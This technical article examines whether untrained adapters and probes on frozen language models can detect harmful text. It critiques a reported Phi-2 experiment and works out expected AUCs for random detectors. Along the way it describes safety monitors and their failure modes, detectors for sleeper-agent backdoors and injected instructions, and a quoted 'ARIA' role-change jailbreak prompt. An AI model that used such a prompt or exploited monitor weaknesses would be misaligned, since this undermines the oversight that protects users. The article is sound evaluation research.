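# Safety signals from untrained adapters on frozen language models, and the controls needed before crediting learning

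## What an untrained detector is, and what its score could show

Developers of large language models now attach small detectors to them. A detector takes numbers the model computes while processing a text and turns them into a single score. A high score should mean that the text is harmful, such as a request for help breaking into a company network or instructions for making a weapon. Developers normally train the detector on examples labelled harmful or harmless. An untrained detector has had no such examples, and its weights (the adjustable numbers inside it) are set at random, so its scores ought to be noise. Sometimes harmful texts score higher than harmless ones anyway. The 2026 post *Zero-Shot Alignment* reported such a signal from an untrained adapter on Phi-2, a small language model.

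This matters because several companies rely on such detectors. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes work behind the detectors that Google DeepMind runs in user-facing versions of Gemini to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. At Anthropic, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues used a very simple detector to screen traffic before a larger classifier, and the whole system flagged 0.05 per cent of production traffic (*Constitutional Classifiers++*, 2026). Most recently, Alfano, Stein and colleagues at Reflection AI trained a detector with about 350,000 parameters on over a million labelled pieces of agent transcripts (*Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, 2026). It caught 93.1 per cent of harmful pieces, compared with 72.7 per cent for a second language model that read the text.

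All of these detectors are trained, but part of a trained detector's score may have been there before the first training step, because the underlying language model already separated the texts or because the test set was easy. To find out how much, one has to know how the detector scored when it was still random.

### From a text to a score

A language model splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a vector for every token, called the token's hidden state or activation, which in large models is thousands of numbers long. A frozen model is a trained language model whose weights stay fixed while something is attached to it. It has already been trained on a vast amount of text, and its hidden states for a phishing email and a soup recipe differ before anyone attaches a detector.

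The simplest detector is a probe, a small classifier that scores a model's hidden states without changing the model. In the linear version that Kramár and colleagues use as a baseline, the developer picks one layer, multiplies each token's hidden state x by a weight vector w, averages the results over the text and adds a constant b. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), then maps the result to a score between 0 and 1. Training means choosing w and b so that the scores match the labels as closely as possible. The probe adds very little computation, since the model computes the hidden states anyway.

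Even an untrained detector involves many design choices that do not come from training. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, point out that averaging scores over all tokens can hide a short dangerous passage in a long harmless prompt. They also tried a running average that gives equal weight to each new token's score and the previous average, and used its highest value as the score for the text. With the same training procedure, this probe did clearly better than one using the plain average. Such choices can also help a random detector, so "untrained" does not mean that no human knowledge of the problem went into it.

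An adapter is a more elaborate attachment, a small added module that transforms hidden states or weights and may feed its result back into the model. The software paper *Adapters* (2023) gives the general form, in which a set of pretrained parameters Θ stays fixed and training adjusts only a second, much smaller set Φ. An untrained adapter is Φ at its starting values, which come from a random initialisation. A number called the seed determines these values, so anyone with the same seed and software can reproduce them.

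A detector needs a single number, but most adapters produce a vector or an altered model. The readout is the last step, which produces that number. In the detector of Alfano and colleagues, the first part compresses the hidden states, the second carries information from token to token, and the readout is a logistic head, w·u + b followed by a sigmoid. A readout may be random, fixed by hand or trained, whether or not the adapter is trained. Much of the confusion about untrained detectors comes from reports that describe the adapter but not the readout.

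### Thresholds, false alarms and AUC

To act on a score, a developer sets a threshold and flags every text that scores above it. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless texts that the detector flags, and the false-negative rate is the share of harmful texts that it misses. Raising the threshold lowers the false-positive rate but raises the false-negative rate.

Suppose three harmful texts score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and four harmless ones score 0.7, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. A threshold of 0.5 catches two of the three harmful texts and wrongly flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25 per cent. A threshold of 0.8 flags no harmless texts but catches only one harmful text. The AUC (area under the curve, also written AUROC) does not depend on a choice of threshold. It is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful text scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one.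 The harmful text scores higher in 10 of the 3 × 4 = 12 possible pairs; the exceptions are the pairs that compare 0.6 and 0.4 with 0.7. The AUC is therefore 10/12, or about 0.83, whereas random scores would give 0.5 on average.

Reversing the sign of every score lowers the AUC from 0.83 to 0.17, although the detector separates the texts exactly as well as before. This rarely matters for a trained detector, because training sets the direction of the scores, but a random linear readout is as likely to give harmful texts the lowest scores as the highest. Someone who sees 0.17, reverses the scores and reports 0.83 has used the labels to choose the direction. That choice is only one yes-or-no decision, but it is a form of fitting, so the detector is no longer strictly untrained.

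A detector can have a respectable AUC and still be useless as a filter. If the scores of both classes follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.83 that is limited to one false alarm per 2,000 harmless texts will catch roughly 3 per cent of the harmful ones. For this reason, Cunningham, Peng and colleagues replaced the ordinary AUC with a version that covers only false-positive rates between 0.1 and 10 per cent, on a logarithmic scale. Alfano and colleagues got their 93.1 per cent at a threshold that flags at most 5 per cent of harmless validation transcripts. An AUC of 0.8 from random weights is interesting as evidence about where information sits, but nobody could deploy the detector.

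### What an adapter does before training

Different adapters start in very different states, and one of the most popular starts by doing nothing at all. LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, is a method from Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*. It leaves a weight matrix W₀ of the model alone and adds the product of two thin matrices to it, so that for an input x the layer's output becomes

h = W₀x + (α/r)BAx.

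W₀ has d rows and k columns, B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The rank r is small, and α is a constant that scales the addition. In GPT-3, d and k can both be 12,288, so at rank two, B and A together contain about 49,000 numbers, while the matrix they adjust contains 151 million.

Hu and colleagues initialize A at random and B to zero. The product BA is then zero for any A, so the adapter leaves the model unchanged, and every seed gives the same model. If the harm scores still vary from seed to seed, the variation comes from a random readout. If the scores stay the same and separate harmful from harmless texts, the separation comes from the frozen model and the readout, not the adapter.

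The adapter starts at BA = 0 so that training begins smoothly. Hayou, Ghosh and Yu (2024), in *The Impact of Initialization on LoRA Finetuning Dynamics*, compared zero B and random A with the reverse, which also gives BA = 0. They found that zero B works better on average, probably because it tolerates larger learning rates. If both matrices started at zero, neither would change during training, because the gradient for each contains the other as a factor.

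A LoRA adapter starts fully random only if the user chooses that setting. In PEFT, a widely used adapter library, the option is `init_lora_weights=False`, which Hugging Face's *LoRA* documentation page recommends only for debugging and testing. With this option BA is no longer zero, so the adapter perturbs the model from the first token. Li, Luo and colleagues (2025) started both matrices away from zero in *Beyond Zero Initialization* and found that the added noise generally did not hurt the fine-tuned result. But the size of the perturbation matters a great deal when testing an untrained adapter, and it depends on settings that reports often omit. If the entries of A and B have the same spread at every rank, the typical size of BAx grows with the square root of r. The usual scaling factor, α/r, then makes the perturbation shrink as the rank rises, while α/√r, also available in PEFT, keeps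 it constant.

Some of the library's other initializations are not meaningfully random. PiSSA builds A and B from the strongest directions in the model's weight matrix, while EVA builds them from the strongest directions in the activations that a dataset produces. An EVA adapter therefore contains some information about the dataset's texts before training begins, but none about their labels. If those texts include the harm benchmark, calling the adapter "untrained" is misleading.

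The older bottleneck adapter starts out doing almost nothing. Houlsby, Giurgiu and colleagues (2019), in *Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning for NLP*, insert a module into each layer that reduces the d numbers of a hidden state to a smaller number m, applies a nonlinear function, expands the result back to d and adds it to the original hidden state. When the weights are near zero, the module adds very little, so its output is almost the same as its input. They drew the weights from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.01. For d = 1,024, m = 64 and a nonlinearity that zeroes negative values, a rough calculation puts the random part at one or two per cent of the hidden state's length. The random part grows with the square of the standard deviation, so at a standard deviation of 1 it would be over a hundred times larger than the hidden state. Houlsby and colleagues tried standard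 deviations from 10⁻⁷ to 1 and found that training was robust below 0.01 and worse when the value was too large. Depending on the standard deviation, a "random bottleneck adapter" can therefore leave the model almost unchanged or ruin its output.

Side modules run alongside the frozen model and take its hidden states as input without changing its computation. *Disentangled Safety Adapters Enable Efficient Guardrails and Flexible Inference-Time Alignment* (Krishna, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes safety classifiers built this way at Apple. A side module needs no harmless starting state because it cannot disturb the model, and with random weights it produces output before any training. The same is true of a random head, which is a readout placed directly on the hidden states.

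Many safety detectors combine the types. *LoRA-Guard* (Elesedy, Esperança and colleagues, 2024) adds LoRA weights to a frozen chat model and sends the result to a new linear head that gives a harmfulness score. While B is zero and the head is still random, the score is a random weighted sum of the chat model's ordinary features. *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) also uses LoRA, but appends a question about the model's behaviour to the transcript and takes the probability of "Yes" as the score. This readout uses the model's own vocabulary instead of a new random head. The task was to detect when a hint or an injected instruction had changed a model's answer, and four models that were asked the question, with no trained monitor, reached AUCs between 0.64 and 0.80. A LoRA monitor of this design would start from about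 there, well above chance, while its adapter is still exactly zero. Training raised the AUC to between 0.96 and 0.98.

### Three meanings of "untrained"

In the strictest sense of "untrained", both the adapter and the readout are random. No labels were used to set any part of the detector, so any agreement between its scores and the harm labels must come from the frozen model, the texts or luck. This holds only if nobody chose the seed, sign, layer or threshold after looking at the results. Drawing two hundred random adapters and reporting only the best one, for example, amounts to training a detector by selection.

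"Untrained" is also used for detectors with a random adapter and a trained readout. Such a detector has learned from labels, which can be enough for it to do well. If the adapter multiplies the hidden state h by a random matrix R and the trained readout is w, the score is w·(Rh) = (Rᵀw)·h, which is a linear probe on the original hidden states. The readout can fully undo R if R keeps all the dimensions; otherwise, the probe is limited to a random subset of directions. The algebra is more complicated for a nonlinear adapter, but the readout still does all the learning. Elesedy and colleagues include the natural comparison, a trained linear head on the chat model's features with no LoRA weights. An adapter can also be partly trained. *LoRA-DA* (2025) describes a variant called LoRA-FA, which keeps A at its random initial values and trains only B, and cites findings that freezing A has little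 effect on final accuracy.

Finally, some people use "untrained" to mean only that the weights were random before training. That describes nearly every detector in use, and a trained detector's results are not evidence about random weights. The random starting weights can still affect the trained detector. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained from different seeds varied a good deal, especially nonlinear ones, so they trained many and kept the best. Some detectors don't start from random weights at all. The largest side module that Krishna and colleagues tested began as a smaller copy of the language model and was first trained to imitate the original, so it had already learned a fair amount of language before safety training.

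### From a correlation to a recogniser of harm

Suppose a detector's weights are all random and its AUC is 0.8. One could make at least four claims from this result, each requiring more evidence than the one before.

The most modest claim is that the score correlates with the harm labels on this dataset. Supporting it requires only an AUC well above 0.5 on enough texts to rule out chance. Any difference between the two sets of texts, including length, could produce this correlation. A claim about the language model also requires showing that the signal shrinks without the model's learned weights, and that wording and length alone do not produce it.

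That evidence would support the claim that the frozen model's hidden states carry information about harm. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on the internal workings of models, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) accept a probe as evidence that information is present, but not that the model uses it. They also describe a detector for "sleeper agents", models with a hidden bad behaviour that a trigger sets off. Its readout was the difference between the average hidden states for a few generic yes-and-no statements. These statements need not relate to the trigger, yet the detector reached an AUC above 0.99. The proposed explanation is that the two groups of hidden states lie so far apart that many directions would separate them. If so, a random direction also has a decent chance of separating them.

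How much the hidden states add beyond the text varies by task. Krishna and colleagues compared a linear probe on a frozen model with a separate 25-million-parameter classifier given only the text. The probe scored 0.83 on hallucinated summaries, against 0.61 for the classifier. On hate speech the scores were 0.97 and 0.92, so most of the probe's performance there could be matched without the large model's hidden states. Oldfield and colleagues reran the same interactions through the same model in altered form, for instance with different formatting, and trained new monitors on the resulting hidden states. Monitors with access to the original computation beat the best of these new monitors by at most 0.014 AUC.

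The third claim is that training the adapter added something. An untrained adapter cannot support this claim, but it can serve as the baseline, because the claim needs a comparison between the trained adapter and many random draws of the same adapter with the same kind of readout. Comparing the trained adapter with a different, simpler detector is not quite enough. In the Apple experiments, the largest side module beat the linear probe by 0.88 to 0.83 on hallucinations and by 0.98 to 0.97 on hate speech, but the two differed in size, structure and starting point as well as training, so the gap reflects all four differences together.

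Readers tend to take the announcement of a harm detector as the last claim, that the system recognises harm as such. That claim needs evidence that the score follows harm when topic, wording and dataset change. If it extends to how the model itself handles harm, it also needs an intervention on the hidden states. Good results on one benchmark are weak evidence for it. Elesedy and colleagues trained LoRA-Guard on one moderation dataset and tested it on another, using the area under the precision-recall curve, a metric similar to AUC that gives more weight to the rare harmful class. On a set of prompts that OpenAI had published, versions trained on ToxicChat, a set of real chatbot conversations, scored only 0.01 to 0.04 lower than versions trained on the OpenAI prompts. In the opposite direction, the best detector fully trained on the OpenAI prompts scored 0.39 on ToxicChat, while a version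 trained on ToxicChat with the same frozen model reached 0.90. Elesedy and colleagues suspect that the drop comes from differences in format, in the kinds of harm covered and in the number of deliberate attempts to get round safety training.

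## Examine a reported case: an untrained attention adapter on Phi-2

*Zero-Shot Alignment*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a spare-time project. Its author had a background in Continental philosophy and had read almost no machine-learning papers. Over five months, using about $20 of computing time, the author built an adapter of about 4.7 million parameters to make a language model distinguish harm "by what it is not" and steer its output away from harm. The author trained the adapter for a few hundred steps, later tried it with random weights, and found that it still seemed to signal harm.

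The frozen model in this case is Phi-2. Microsoft's model card describes it as a 2.7-billion-parameter model trained only to predict the next word, with no reinforcement learning from human feedback and no instruction tuning. Phi-2 was therefore not trained to refuse harmful requests, so an adapter could not pick up a signal from such training. Any information about harm in Phi-2's hidden states comes from the text it was trained to predict.

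### Two heads and a gate

The adapter passes Phi-2's final hidden states, which the model uses to predict the next token, through two attention heads. An attention head lets a token gather information from other tokens in the context. It multiplies the hidden states by matrices, which are normally learned but here are random, to get a query q for the current token and a key kⱼ and value vⱼ for every token j. It then computes a score sⱼ = q·kⱼ/√d for each key, where d is the dimension of the key vectors, turns the scores into weights aⱼ, and outputs the weighted sum Σⱼ aⱼvⱼ.

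The two heads differ in how they turn scores into weights. The positive head uses softmax, the standard choice, which makes the weights add up to one, so a token can gain weight only if others lose it. The negative head applies the sigmoid to each score separately. Its weights can all be high or all be low. A gate g between 0 and 1 then combines the outputs p and n of the two heads:

logic vector = p·g − n·(1 − g).

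The author calls the length (norm) of this vector the dissonance score. According to the post's technical summary, which Gemini wrote at the author's request, the vector stays small while g is near 0.5 and grows when a prompt pushes the model strongly in one direction, because one head then dominates.

The formula supports this only weakly. At g = 0.5 the vector is (p − n)/2, which is small only if p and n are nearly equal. Two heads with separate random value matrices produce vectors that are close to perpendicular. If both vectors have length 1, the score is 0.71 at g = 0.5 and 1 at g = 0 or g = 1, so the gate can raise the score by at most about 41 per cent. A change in the length of p or n can easily have a larger effect.

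### What happened with random weights

In the main experiment, Phi-2 ran a power grid during a winter storm. Over 17 cycles, it received instructions to reduce or cut power to sites including a senior living facility. The stated reasons were "maintenance" and "optimization", and the prompts left out the freezing temperatures and the deaths. The run ended once the deaths passed a threshold, and the model received a final message that its decisions correlated with 65 deaths.

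With random weights, the negative head gave what the author calls suppression signals at 14 of the 17 steps before that message, and a warning came before every harmful transition. The adapter's other output, a raw danger score, was noise on Phi-2. The author then tested a random adapter on a Qwen model, one of Alibaba's open models, and considers this test the cleanest evidence. The author reports much clearer metrics for it, but the post gives no figures.

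The author suggests that a model has to discard the thought of hurting people to carry out such instructions. In this account, softmax amplifies what the model already weights most heavily, while the sigmoid head doesn't have to choose between tokens and so retains the rest. Comparing the two then reveals the discarded considerations. The author hedges this explanation ("at least that's my understanding") and adds that Phi-2's own processing may not contain the split that the adapter imposes. A reply in the comments, also drafted by Gemini, goes further and calls the result proof that models know what they are suppressing.

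A difficulty with the idea of a record is that, according to the summary, both heads start from the same final hidden states. Neither receives the attention weights from Phi-2's own layers, so the sigmoid head has no separate access to what Phi-2 considered and dropped. A rejected consideration may well leave a trace in the final hidden states, but the softmax head receives that trace too.

The labels are a bigger problem. By the author's account, the steps were relabelled from benign to harmful after the fact. The cold made them harmful, but the prompts did not mention it. On a mild day, the same steps would have been labelled benign, even though the text and scores would have been identical. The flags may have responded to ominous wording, such as cutting power to a home for old people, but they cannot have responded to the cold that caused the deaths.

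The fact that a warning came before every harmful transition also adds little. If 14 of 17 steps have warnings and the three without them fall at random, the chance that two given neighbouring steps both lack a warning is (3/17) × (2/16), or about 2 per cent. Almost any event in such a run will therefore have a warning shortly before it.

### Why the score may simply track length

Small random weights give attention scores close to zero. Softmax then treats all L tokens in the context alike and gives each a weight of about 1/L, so the positive head outputs the average of its value vectors. (*Limitations of Normalization in Attention Mechanism* (2025) describes a similar flattening as contexts grow.) The sigmoid of zero is ½, so the negative head gives every token a weight of about ½ and outputs half the sum:

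p ≈ v̄ₚ and n ≈ (L/2)·v̄ₙ,

where v̄ₚ and v̄ₙ are the two heads' average value vectors. If these have similar lengths, n is 50 times as long as p at 100 tokens and 500 times as long at 1,000. With the gate near 0.5 the dissonance score is then roughly (L/4)·|v̄ₙ|. The softmax head hardly affects it, and the supposed tension between the heads comes down to the size of one of them.

How fast the score grows depends on how much the tokens' value vectors have in common. If each value vector is a shared part μ plus an independent remainder with mean squared length τ², the squared length of their sum is about L²|μ|² + Lτ². The shared part's contribution to the length therefore grows in proportion to L, and the remainder's in proportion to √L. Larger random weights do not remove the growth, because they spread the attention scores around zero and the average sigmoid weight over many random draws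 is still ½. A particular seed may shift all the attention scores in one direction, which changes the slope.

Ramapuram, Danieli and colleagues (2024), in *Theory, Analysis, and Best Practices for Sigmoid Self-Attention*, identify this problem, large initial attention norms, as the central difficulty with plain sigmoid attention. They add −log L, where L is the sequence length, to every score before applying the sigmoid. A token with a score of zero then gets a weight of 1/(1 + L), and the weights add up to almost one at any length. Yaman, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Transformer Accelerator for Accurate Outdoor Localization*, used the same correction in a model that locates a vehicle from radio signals. Across three outdoor routes, it cut the average error from 0.53–1.25 metres to 0.38–0.82 metres. Those attention heads were trained on inputs of a fixed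 128 tokens, and training alone had not made up for the missing correction.

The post's description of the Phi-2 adapter includes no such bias or division by length, and gives the lack of normalisation as the purpose of the negative head. A normalisation step elsewhere in the code could still cancel the effect, so length growth is only a hypothesis about this experiment. The post links to the code, so anyone who runs it can test this by plotting the score against the number of tokens.

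Suppose each cycle added 100 tokens to a running context (1,700 in all, within Phi-2's limit of 2,048) and the score grew in proportion to length. The score at step t would then be t times the score at step 1, and any threshold between three and four times the first score would flag steps 4 to 17, or 14 of 17, whatever the instructions were. The author does not report which three steps went unflagged. If they were the first three, length becomes the most likely explanation, but if they were scattered, it becomes much less plausible. Length would also matter far less if every cycle began with a fresh prompt.

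The Qwen result does not help to decide, because this kind of growth comes from the adapter and would appear on top of any model. Agreement between seeds would not help much either. The sign of a random linear readout can change from seed to seed, but a norm is never negative, and a random matrix with m output dimensions stretches any given vector by nearly the same factor for each seed, with a scatter of about 1/√(2m), or 4 per cent for m = 256. While the attention weights are all close to ½ and the gate stays near its middle, the norm therefore measures the length of the summed hidden states, |Σⱼhⱼ|, for nearly every seed. The agreement would look like a robust discovery, although this length can be computed without an adapter.

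The gate could change this if it takes the raw outputs of the heads as input, because the growing n may then push g towards 0 or 1, depending on the seed. The score keeps all of the length growth when g is near 0 and loses it when g is near 1. A single seed could therefore show a strong effect or none.

Length also affects random attention in less obvious ways. *Transformers Are Born Biased* (2026) derives that, in a simplified stack of randomly initialised attention layers, the tokens of a text become more similar to each other with every layer, but more slowly in longer texts.

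### Fourteen out of seventeen

The value of an 82 per cent hit rate depends on how often the same detector flags harmless steps, which the author does not report. The relabelled run seems to have had no harmless steps to count.

If the detector flags any step with probability q, regardless of content, and the steps are independent, the chance of 14 or more flags in 17 steps is

P = Σₖ C(17, k)·qᵏ·(1 − q)¹⁷⁻ᵏ, for k from 14 to 17,

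where C(17, k) is the number of ways to choose k steps out of 17.

| Share of all steps flagged | Chance of 14 or more flags in 17 |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.006 |
| 80% | 0.55 |
| 90% | 0.92 |

Whether the result is striking or ordinary depends on how many flags a matched harmless run of 17 steps would produce, which nobody has measured. If that run produced eight flags, a one-sided Fisher exact test (a standard comparison of two small proportions) would give a probability of 0.035 for a difference at least this large arising by chance. With nine flags, the probability would be 0.07, which most researchers would not accept as evidence.

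Even those figures overstate the evidence, because successive steps are not independent. They share one set of random weights and one scenario, and if the context accumulates, step 12 contains nearly all the text of step 11. When neighbouring values in a series of n have correlation ρ, the series is equivalent to roughly n(1 − ρ)/(1 + ρ) independent observations. With ρ = 0.8, 17 steps are equivalent to about two. If the score just rises with length, the run provides only one observation, the step at which the score crossed the threshold.

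### The adapter changes the text it measures

The author volunteers another objection, the "measurement problem". The adapter adds its logic vector back into the computation at every generation step. This changes which token Phi-2 produces, which changes the next hidden states, from which the adapter computes its next score. By the tenth token, the author writes, nobody can tell whether the model would have avoided the danger by itself or did so because of the steering at tokens one to nine.

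This is correct, and it affects the score as well as the behaviour. Random weights make the injected vector arbitrary, and a large enough vector can send a small model into repetition. Repeated tokens tend to have similar value vectors, so their sum in the sigmoid head grows at the faster rate, in proportion to L. The larger injected vector then disrupts the model more. This loop alone could produce a high score late in a run.

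One example in the post looks like such a case, though the author does not specify whether the adapter was trained. The prompt told the model that it was no longer an AI but "ARIA", a character with no ethical guidelines. Without steering, Phi-2 wrote a dull chat log, with a mean danger score of 0.5335 and a peak of 0.95. With steering, it wrote a string of negations that decayed into "No. No. No.", with a mean of 0.5328 and a peak of 26.13. The author's printout marks the steered version as safer because its mean was 0.0007 lower, even though its peak was about 27 times higher.

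Some of the behaviour that the author credits to the adapter may come from Phi-2 itself. After the message about the deaths, the model repeated the prompt and added a multiple-choice question about what to do next. The author takes this as a sign that the adapter had left the options evenly matched. In other tests the model took the role of a professor lecturing a student about the dangers of a request. Microsoft warns that Phi-2 often produces irrelevant extra text and textbook-like responses because its training data consisted mainly of textbooks. One would expect such a model to produce quiz questions and lectures, so the same prompts would have to be run without the adapter to find out whether it contributed anything.

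### How labels get into an untrained detector

Nobody trained the random adapter on examples of harm. But a person who knows which texts are harmful still makes many decisions about the test, and each decision can leak information about the labels into the result.

| Choice | How the labels get in | In the Phi-2 experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Sign | Deciding after the results whether high or low scores mean harm | High means harm, in line with the author's theory |
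| Threshold | Moving the cut-off until the harmful texts lie above it | No stated rule for what counts as a signal |
| Layer | Trying several and keeping the best | Final hidden states, as part of the design |
| Seed | Drawing several adapters and reporting the most convincing | Number of seeds not stated |
| Summary statistic | Comparing norm, mean, peak and single heads on labelled texts | The danger score was noise, and the dissonance became the signal |
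| Prompts | Dropping or rewriting scenarios that show nothing | One scenario in detail, out of many tests |
| Stopping point | Ending the run when the harm or the signal looks clear | The run ended when deaths passed a threshold |

These choices make a flattering result more likely by chance, though they don't imply that the author went looking for one. A detector that flags half of all steps at random reaches 14 of 17 with probability 0.006. Allowing either sign, two summary statistics and ten seeds raises the chance that at least one combination reaches 14 to about 23 per cent, if the statistics and seeds are treated as independent.

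The adapter's design could also produce a safety signal without training. The author replaced vector subtraction with vector injection after seeing what the earlier version did to prompts, and noticed that numerical precision changed the scores considerably. Even with fresh random weights, the adapter reflects those months of adjustment. The precision effect is also a concern because Microsoft lists a known overflow problem in Phi-2's attention with 16-bit numbers, and a signal that depends on rounding may have little to do with harm.

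### A rerun that could settle it

The rerun needs texts that explicitly state the harmful fact. It should use 40 power-grid scenarios of 16 steps each. In every scenario, eight steps cut power to an occupied building on a freezing night, and eight matched steps cut power to an empty one, with the same wording otherwise and as nearly as possible the same number of tokens. The steps should be shuffled separately for each scenario, so that harmful and harmless steps have the same average position and the same average amount of text before them. Each scenario also needs a version in which all 16 buildings are empty. A harmless step late in a mixed run still has harmful steps in its context, so only the all-harmless runs give a false-positive rate unaffected by harmful context.

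The next step is to run Phi-2 on these texts without the adapter, in 32-bit precision, generating the replies once and saving them along with the hidden states. The adapters then compute their scores from the saved states without injecting anything, so the text is the same for every seed and the feedback loop cannot start. Scoring with 200 random adapters takes little more compute than scoring with one, but these are not 200 independent experiments, because all the adapters score the same 40 scenarios. Adding seeds shows how much the result depends on the random draw, but showing that it holds beyond these texts requires more scenarios.

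Before the first run, publish the rules. A workable set would be:

- Higher dissonance means harm.
- The score is the norm of the logic vector at the last token of each instruction.
- The threshold is the 95th percentile of the scores on a separate batch of harmless scenarios.
- The seeds are 0 to 199, and the report includes all of them.
- Every run lasts 16 steps, whatever happens in it.

Each adapter can be tested by counting the scenarios in which the harmful steps have a higher mean score than the harmless steps. Fair coin flips would give a count of 26 or more out of 40 about 4 per cent of the time.

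Three extra scores would separate the explanations: the number of tokens so far (the simplest text-only baseline), the norm of the summed hidden states with no adapter, and the dissonance with the negative head's output divided by L. If length explains the original result, the dissonance will also rise during the all-harmless runs, and dividing by L will remove most of the rise. If the author is right, harmful steps will score higher than harmless ones at the same position, and the gap will remain after the division. The gap should also be larger than the one from the summed hidden states alone, since otherwise the two opposed heads have contributed nothing. Giving both heads the same random matrices, so that only softmax and sigmoid differ, would test the opposition directly.

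A separate experiment should then test steering by turning the injection on and comparing the adapter's vector with a random vector of the same length injected at the same tokens. If both produce the lectures and the strings of "No", something other than the logic vector's content is changing Phi-2's behaviour.

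## Calculate how well random weights should do

A rerun of this kind needs an expected score for comparison. A few lines of algebra give this score for the simplest untrained detector, which multiplies a text's hidden state h by a random vector w. The expected score depends mainly on how far apart the hidden states of harmful and harmless texts are and on how many directions they spread over.

### The separation along a random direction

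Let δ be the difference between the mean hidden state of the harmful texts and that of the harmless ones. Assume that both classes scatter around their means in the same way, and write Σ for the covariance matrix that describes this scatter. The mean scores of the two classes then differ by w·δ, and within each class the scores have variance wᵀΣw. Dividing the distance between the means by the standard deviation gives the separation

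d′ = w·δ / √(wᵀΣw).

If the scores in each class follow a bell curve, d′ fixes the AUC. Take a random harmful text and a random harmless one and subtract the second score from the first. In units of the within-class spread, the difference has mean d′ and standard deviation √2, and the AUC is the probability that it is positive:

AUC = Φ(d′/√2),

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, uses the formula in reverse to turn measured AUCs into separations. Trained probes for unsafe prompts reached AUCs between 0.878 and 0.931 on four models in that work, which corresponds to separations of roughly 1.6 to 2.1.

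Now suppose that the hidden states vary in k directions, with the same spread σ in each. The length of w cancels out, and the formula shrinks to

d′ = D·cos θ,

where θ is the angle between w and δ within those k directions, and D = |δ|/σ is the separation along the best direction, δ itself. To see how large cos θ usually is, draw k perpendicular axes with one of them along δ. The squares of the cosines between w and these axes add up to 1. A random w favours no axis, so cos²θ averages 1/k, and the root mean square of d′ is D/√k.

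Real hidden states do not have equal spread, and Tsatsos's results suggest how much this matters. In models distilled by further training on another model's reasoning, the direction from safe to unsafe prompts had rotated by 30 to 35 degrees. By the cosine rule, the old probe should have kept 82 to 86 per cent of the available separation. It kept 88 to 98 per cent, perhaps because part of the rotation went into directions that do not affect the probe's score. In instruction-tuned models, the probe sometimes did better than the rule predicted and sometimes worse. Results from four model families are limited evidence, but they suggest that the rule is usable as a first estimate.

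### Ten directions or four thousand

If D = 3, the best direction has an AUC of Φ(3/√2) = 0.98. With k = 10, |cos θ| averages 0.26, and a direction at that angle has d′ = 0.78 and an AUC of 0.71. The average AUC over all random directions is slightly lower, 0.69, because the AUC rises more slowly as d′ grows.

| Directions with equal spread (k) | Average AUC of one random direction | Average AUC of the best of 100 |
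|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| 100 | 0.57 | 0.72 |
| 4,096 | 0.51 | 0.54 |

Both columns assume that someone reverses the scores whenever the AUC falls below 0.5. D = 3 is also high compared with the probes above. With D = 2 and k = 10, a random direction gets an AUC of 0.64 on average.

Without the reversal, the average AUC is exactly 0.5 for every k and D, because w and −w are equally likely and their AUCs add up to 1. Many individual directions can still be informative. At k = 10, about a third of random directions have an AUC above 0.75 or below 0.25. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that random directions stayed near 0.5 at every layer of six models when the task was to tell test prompts from ordinary conversations. That result is informative because the individual draws stayed close to 0.5, since their mean would have been about 0.5 in any case.

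The last column of the table shows how much a search can achieve. In ten dimensions, the best of 100 random directions typically has a cosine of about 0.76 with δ, which is not far from what a trained probe would find. With 4,096 equal directions, the largest cosine among 100 draws is about 0.04, and 10,000 draws would raise the best AUC to no more than 0.55. Fixing the signs in advance lowers the best AUC among 100 draws from 0.94 to 0.93 in ten dimensions and from 0.54 to 0.53 in 4,096.

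These figures assume an unlimited supply of texts. On a benchmark with 100 harmful and 100 harmless texts, the AUC of an uninformative detector has a standard deviation of about 0.04. The best of 100 such detectors, with the sign chosen afterwards, will score about 0.61 by luck. With D = 3 and 4,096 equal directions, the best detector would score about 0.62 on the benchmark but only roughly 0.51 on new texts. In ten dimensions, the best detector would keep nearly all of its 0.94 on new texts, because the search has found a direction that separates the classes.

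### Counting the directions

Llama-3.1-8B has hidden states of 4,096 numbers, but these numbers rise and fall together, so the states spread over far fewer directions. The usual measure is the participation ratio

PR = (Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²,

where the λᵢ are the eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, that is, the variances along its perpendicular principal directions. *Off-Axis, On Purpose* (2026) describes the ratio as the number of equally active dimensions that would reproduce the same spectrum. Ten directions with equal variance give 10. If one direction carries all the variance, the ratio is 1.

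Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts*, measured it in four open models, using 240 texts for each (128 for GPT-OSS). The end-of-prompt token is a formatting token just before the model's reply, where the refusal decision can be read off. Content tokens are the tokens of the request itself. "Standardised" means each coordinate was first divided by its own standard deviation.

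| Model | End-of-prompt token | Same token, standardised | Last content token | Average of content tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 14.7 | 20.3 | 62.8 | 40.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 8.6 | 13.5 | 42.4 | 32.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 10.2 | 14.2 | 97.3 | 26.7 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 9.4 | 12.8 | not measured | not measured |

The low values at the end of the prompt come mostly from correlations between coordinates. When Reblitz-Richardson shuffled each coordinate's values between texts, which keeps its variance but destroys those correlations, the ratio became 12 to 25 times larger.

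Simply substituting these ratios for k gives a random direction at the end-of-prompt token an average AUC between 0.66 and 0.71 when D = 3 and the sign is chosen. At a ratio of 40, the average is 0.60. A detector with random weights could therefore score higher when it reads the last formatting token than when it reads the request, provided the classes are equally far apart at both places.

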